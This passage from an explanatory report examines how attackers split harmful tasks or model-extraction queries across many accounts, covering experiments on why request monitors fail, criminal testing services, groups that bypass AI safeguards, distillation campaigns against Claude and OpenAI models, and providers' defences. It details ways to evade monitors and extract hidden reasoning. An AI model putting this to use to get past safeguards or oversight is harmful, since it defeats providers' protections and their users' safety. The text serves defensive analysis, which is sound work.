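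Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including no defence, on artificial programming tasks whose results a computer could check. A policy was acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same functions as the attacker's and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table shows some of the results when the attacker made one attempt. The last row is a theoretical reference, not one of the ten policies.

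| Policy | Attack success rate | Legitimate requests for the same functions blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging each request with a summary of related ones | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Perfect recognition of functions, with one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |
| Knowing who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

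No other policy that met both caps did better than 97.64%. On types of task that were new to the defences, every policy within the caps allowed at least 99% of attacks to succeed with one attempt and 100% with two.

Sun and colleagues gave the policy with perfect recognition the exact function each request would provide, which is information no real service has. The policy stopped every attack when it treated all users as one actor, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the legitimate requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no legitimate requests and stopped no attacks that used new accounts.

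*TwinGate* (2026), whose first author is also Sun, describes a detector for traffic without account information. In its original tests, the detector outperformed three other methods, one of which wrongly blocked more than 10% of legitimate requests. In the later tests, it could not stop any attacks while staying within both caps. Settings that met only the 1% cap blocked between 43% and 63% of unrelated requests.

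The clustering monitor's result is weaker evidence against Brown and colleagues' design than it may appear from the table, because Sun and colleagues used a much smaller language model as the judge and showed it only the first 400 characters of each request. For most legitimate requests, this text ended before the user had asked for anything. A better judge still could not overcome the mathematical limit in cases where that limit applies.

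The two sets of results differ mainly because the experiments used different legitimate traffic. Sun and colleagues matched each piece of an attack with at least ten legitimate requests for the same function. Brown and colleagues used general coding and web traffic, in which few people would have asked for the same things as the attacker. How well a monitor could work at a real company therefore depends on how often legitimate customers ask for the pieces of a harmful task, which neither experiment measured.

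The limit also does not apply directly to the probing that Sabolić and colleagues studied. Those queries contained harmful requests, which few legitimate users would send, so a monitor could look for that content. The weaknesses Sabolić and colleagues found are specific to clustering and might not affect other defences.

### Copying a model through many accounts

Model extraction is closer to the situation in the proof because each query can be an ordinary question. Khilar studied what a provider can detect from such queries when it cannot link the accounts. The study used about a million real chat messages and treated each network address as an account. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose combined topics were unusual compared with those of groups from earlier weeks.

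In each simulated extraction campaign, 50 accounts sent questions from a public dataset, each account only as active as an ordinary user. In weeks Khilar had reserved for the final test, the monitors detected a campaign on mathematics 86% to 100% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately had detected almost no campaigns. But the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all monitored accounts. When attackers controlled 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably with few false alarms. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 accounts would be 0.05% of the total.

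This kind of monitor detects a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most unusual group of legitimate users that week. If a legitimate group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, no monitor can detect the campaign more than α/π of the time. For example, if such a group appears in 20% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no monitor can detect the campaign more than 5% of the time. Some legitimate groups do behave similarly. When Khilar simulated a customer testing a model from three or ten accounts, one detector raised an alarm about 80% of the time.

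If the campaign differs even slightly from legitimate groups, patience helps. The best possible test needs about

ln(1/α) / d

weeks on average, where d measures how much a campaign changes the distribution of the monitor's weekly scores. With α = 1% and d = 0.5, this is about nine weeks, and halving the difference doubles the wait. A campaign that imitates ordinary users closely may therefore finish before the provider notices it. But imitation also reduces what the attacker gains. In a small experiment, the campaigns that escaped every detector gave the copied model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did.

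### Evidence from outside the requests

Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs a reliable way to link accounts, a cost for new identities, or control over how people use the answers. The requests alone cannot provide any of these.

Partial linkage can help. When Khilar's monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts already identified, it found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. This result is optimistic because the test used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew how many accounts the campaign had. Still, it suggests that a few shared payment cards could expose a much larger group.

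A charge for new accounts would have to be much higher to stop a decomposition attack than to stop a long search, because a decomposition attack needs far fewer accounts. In the earlier cost example, the attacker needed 5,000 accounts. In one test by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who used a new account for every request needed an average of 3.45 accounts per task without a defence and 5.42 against the policy that blocked the most. Even against that policy, the accounts would cost less than $6 per task at $1 each, or about $540 at $100 each. Every legitimate newcomer would face the same charge.

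Controlling answers can work even if the provider never discovers who owns the accounts. Sun and colleagues suggest restricting the user's tools and permissions, and running code in a closed environment. For example, a service could let customers run a security program only against computers they had proved they owned. Such restrictions would do little to prevent model extraction, because the attacker wants the answers themselves.

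A provider can also gather new evidence by experimenting. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that shifted its work this way, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of legitimate teams that had backup accounts for such interruptions. The experiment would take about three months and slow down any innocent customers in the group.

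## Incident reports: criminal testing services and networks of fraudulent accounts

Criminals rarely disclose how many queries they send, so most public information about real attacks comes from police, lawsuits and the targeted companies. The clearest public cases of evasion involve malware and email. The most detailed figures on networks of fraudulent accounts come from companies that accuse competitors of copying their language models.

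### Testing malware before release

Counter-antivirus services let malware writers test whether antivirus programs will detect their malware before they send it to victims. The customer uploads a file, and the service automatically scans it with many commercial antivirus products and reports whether they detect it. This gives the customer something close to label-only access to many classifiers at once.

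AVCheck was one of these services until police took it offline on 27 May 2025. Two days later, officials announced that they had seized four domains and a server. CyberScoop reported that the seizure notices carried the logos of the US Justice Department, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Dutch and Finnish police. The notices also appeared on the sites of two related services, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru, which offered "crypting", or disguising malware so that antivirus programs do not recognise it. A criminal could pay one service to alter a program and another to test the result.

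*AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), cites a Dutch police statement that AVCheck was one of the world's most widely used services of its kind. That ranking does not show how many files criminals tested, or how many versions of a program they typically tried before one passed.

According to ITPro's *AVCheck cyber crime service snared in police takedown*, investigators made undercover purchases from the services and confirmed that the services were designed for crime. They also examined email addresses and other data that connected the services to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. An antivirus company might never have noticed the tests in its own records, because a testing service can run copies of the product that do not report back.

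### A copied email filter

Proofpoint sells a filter that scores incoming email and blocks what looks like spam. In 2019 the filter also wrote scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes how anyone who collected these scores could train a copy of the classifier and study it to learn how to write malicious emails that scored better.

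Machine learning researchers did this, according to AVID, a public database of vulnerabilities in AI systems. They built the copy, used it to get emails past the live filter, and presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference, in 2019. Neither MITRE nor AVID gives the number of emails they needed. The case shows that evasion through a surrogate model worked against a commercial filter, but it isn't evidence that criminals used the method, because the researchers disclosed the weakness themselves.

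The scores gave every recipient score-based access to the filter. An attacker with a mailbox behind the filter could therefore send test messages to that mailbox and see their scores.

### Stolen accounts and free ones

An attacker who needs many accounts can steal them. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of collecting credentials that customers of AI services had exposed publicly and using them to get into the customers' accounts. Microsoft also accuses four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam of developing tools to bypass the safeguards of such services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service.

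Microsoft filed its lawsuit under seal in December 2024, and the court unsealed it in mid-January. According to the law firm Akin Gump, in *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*, the network allegedly aimed to produce forbidden images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft describes the network as global, which gives little idea of how many accounts or queries it used.

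Stolen accounts also make strict bans more harmful, because a provider that closes one cuts off a paying customer along with the attacker.

Automated Libra, a group based in South Africa, opened its own accounts to get computing power for mining cryptocurrency. It did not attack classifiers, but its activity shows how fast one group can create accounts. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the group mainly targeted free trials of cloud services. Each trial offers little computing power, so the group automated its operations with methods that software companies use to test and release code.

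At its peak in November 2022, the group created three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, a site where programmers store and run code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Freejacking Campaign By PurpleUrchin Bypasses Captchas*. At that pace, opening the 5,000 accounts in the earlier cost example would take 17 to 28 hours. The group did not keep up this pace for long. The monthly total in Vumetric's *Hackers use CAPTCHA bypass to make 20K GitHub accounts in a month* (2023) averages about one account every two minutes, so 5,000 would take about a week.

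Even competent investigators can miss most of a network's accounts in their first count. Sysdig, which exposed the operation in October 2022, identified 3,200 accounts. Unit 42 later analysed more than 250 gigabytes of the group's data and counted over 130,000 accounts created since August 2019, about 40 times as many. According to SC Magazine, the accounts were on several platforms, including GitHub and the cloud services Heroku and Togglebox. The group created some of them after Sysdig's report, but 20,000 accounts in a month explain only a small part of the difference.

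### Campaigns to copy language models

Language model companies have published much larger numbers, but for model extraction rather than evasion. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each exchange, a request and Claude's answer, corresponds to one query. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

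Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies used proxy services, which resell access and spread customers' requests over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated requests from other customers. Just Security notes that banning individual accounts achieved little because others replaced them within hours.

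The 24,000 accounts sent an average of about 670 requests each over the whole period, but some sent far more. Moonshot sent its 3.4 million requests through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 each. Neither average would stand out at a service whose customers may send thousands of requests a minute.

By September, Anthropic had disrupted further campaigns, which it attributed to seven Chinese companies. The table gives the totals from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and the daily averages calculated from them. The account figures often cover only part of a campaign, and a dash means Anthropic gives no account figure.

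| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | 1,500 |

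The total is about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the number in February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, more than four times as many queries as the UK AI Security Institute needed for its whole search against Anthropic's classifiers. Divided among 3,500 accounts, the peak is about 860 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

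Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as those of their own models. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day if evenly divided. Because these requests came from real people with real tasks, a monitor that looks for unnatural questions would flag few of them. This is close to the situation in the proof by Sun and colleagues, in which the attacker's requests look exactly like those of legitimate users.

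The forwarded requests included names, email addresses and company data from people who thought they were using a Chinese model. An American company received this information, and its investigators later described some of it in a public report. Monitoring queries can therefore reduce the privacy of people who never knowingly used the service.

A company can train a copy of a model without sending the original any queries. Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, and infers that the purpose was to collect customers' conversations. Rate limits and bans can restrict a reseller's accounts, but they don't affect records the reseller has already sold.

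### What exposed the campaigns

Anthropic's February announcement describes several kinds of evidence:

- **Shared payments.** DeepSeek's accounts had payment methods in common.
- **Synchronised timing.** The same accounts sent coordinated traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic thought they were sharing out the work to increase speed and avoid detection.
- **Repeated prompt structure.** Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.
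- **Request metadata.** This is information that accompanies a request, as distinct from its text. Anthropic used it to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and found that Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **Product timing.** MiniMax's activity fitted its public release plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
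- **Reports from other companies.** In some cases, Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own services.

Payments and metadata are the kind of evidence from outside the requests that the experiments on linkage suggested a provider would need. Each can mislead on its own. For example, a university may pay for many students' accounts with one card. Several signs together are stronger evidence because few legitimate groups would show all of them.

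The listed signals helped Anthropic catch the campaigns it found, but they also reflect mistakes by the operators. A campaign with separate payments, irregular timing and varied prompts would leave fewer traces and might never appear in a public report. It is unknown how well the signals would work against these more careful campaigns.

### OpenAI's case and the American advisory

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an attempt to extract the "protected reasoning" of its models, the internal record that a model produces while working through a task. Users normally see only a summary of this record. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models through ordinary access, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations.

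OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Outsiders can therefore judge the claim only by how much they trust OpenAI and how well the claim fits other accounts.

Three US agencies had made broader accusations earlier that month. In a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens of text from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

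The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for three signals in particular:

- An account uses far more than its type of subscription would suggest. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.
- A new account immediately uses the maximum it is allowed. Most new customers take time to build something that needs so many answers.
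- Traffic reaches the volume of a large enterprise. This is suspicious when the account supposedly belongs to an individual or a small firm.

A provider can check these signals from usage records alone, without reading anyone's requests. But a start-up could set off all three on the day it launches a popular product, so the signals are better reasons to ask a customer for more information than to close the account at once.

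The agencies also want companies to compare evidence. A campaign may divide its requests among a model's developer, cloud platforms that host the model, and services that resell access to several models. Each company then sees only some of the requests, which may look like those of an ordinary customer. Combining records can reveal the whole campaign, but it also gives more companies information about legitimate customers.

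Their remaining recommendation is that a company that suspects extraction should subtly alter its answers to make them less useful for training, without alerting the attacker. A wrongly suspected customer would also receive worse answers without knowing why, and could build a product on them. If the company openly refused to answer, that customer would at least have a decision to appeal.

### The defences announced in response

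Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the reduction in extracted reasoning tokens as 10 to 100 times. This is the same range, since a tenfold reduction leaves 10% and a hundredfold reduction leaves 1%. It is a wide range, in which a campaign that once harvested 10 million tokens would still get between 100,000 and 1 million.

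The amount of data that distillers obtain may also fall by less than the amount Anthropic observes. Suppose that they harvest 100 units of data, and Anthropic can see 80 of them. New defences cut the visible part by 90%, to 8, but some of the activity moves to accounts that Anthropic does not recognise, and the hidden part grows from 20 to 40. The total has then fallen to 48, a drop of only 52%. Nobody outside the company can tell how much activity has moved this way, and Anthropic may not know either.

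Several of the defences make each answer less useful to attackers instead of trying to identify them. For example, Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning in place of the original. An OpenAI experiment supports this approach. According to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news article on OpenAI's announcement of 20 November, OpenAI trained copies of the same model on either exact reasoning or summaries with final answers. The copies trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Even when the reasoning is hidden, though, a copy can still learn from the answers.

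That announcement, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, describes defences for single requests and others for whole campaigns. OpenAI tested the single-request defences by having six AI models try to extract protected reasoning. The average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

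Anthropic describes one company that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different approach. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the successful approaches in a larger campaign. A low average success rate across many approaches can therefore be misleading, because a real attacker would drop the ones that fail and keep any that work well. Such testing also gives the provider a chance to detect the attacker, because thousands of rejected requests are conspicuous if the provider can link them.

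OpenAI now bans whole networks of accounts at once, typically thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic likewise tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can close them all together. This prevents the attacker from using the surviving accounts while replacing the lost ones. It also makes linking errors more harmful, because a single error can close the account of someone who merely shares a network with the attacker.

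Stronger safeguards on one model can lead attackers to switch to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because they judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

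### The burden on legitimate developers

Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its new defences below 0.1%, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The effect on customers depends on what the rate measures. If it is the share of legitimate requests blocked, a developer who sends 10,000 requests a day could lose up to ten. If it is the share of legitimate accounts, up to 100 of every 100,000 customers would be affected, perhaps repeatedly.

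The rate also leaves out restrictions that apply to everyone. Developers investigating a mistake by Claude can now see only a summary of its reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts (those that connect through software) from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Some developers make such changes for innocent reasons, such as shortening a long conversation to save money. They would have to redesign their programs, but would not count as false positives because no detector has flagged them.

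Anthropic can require identity verification from accounts that show signs of abuse, such as reselling access or operating from an unsupported country, and bans those that do not comply. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploit most. Legitimate students, researchers and founders of small companies therefore face more scrutiny too.

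### How far outsiders can rely on the counts

The companies that publish these figures compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses its February findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation and stronger export controls. These interests do not make the figures wrong, but they may affect which cases the companies publish and how they describe them.

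Their accounts partly support one another. OpenAI warned US lawmakers in a memo on 12 February 2026, before Anthropic's announcement, that DeepSeek was copying its models by disguised means. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Just Security treats a disclosure by OpenAI to a congressional committee as corroboration of Anthropic's account. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, quotes a White House memorandum of April 2026 that similarly describes industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. These sources are not fully independent, however, because Anthropic says it shares technical evidence with other AI companies and the authorities.

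The advisory has at least one date problem. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or may have given the wrong period. Either way, readers should be cautious about the list's details.

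The exchange counts may include activity that was not extraction. Proxy networks carried other customers' requests, and Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it forwarded, so it is unclear how many it used for training. Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and development. Adding the companies' account totals together could count the same account three times, because some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

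Anthropic can count only the exchanges that it recognised, and the 40-fold gap between the two counts of Automated Libra's accounts shows how much investigators can overlook. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of any of its policies. The 24,000 accounts from February would be less than 2% of that number, but the total does not show how many other accounts took part in extraction without being identified.

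A court could test the evidence because both sides could examine it. When Anthropic first accused the three companies, it had not announced any lawsuits against them (Fortune, 2026). Proving the facts might not settle the legal question. LawAI, a research organisation, thinks the attacks, as AI companies describe them, are very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim under current law. It argues that breaking terms of service is not in itself theft, and regards false identities and other ways around access limits as the more serious legal issue. A court might therefore care more about how a company obtained the accounts than about how many million answers it collected.
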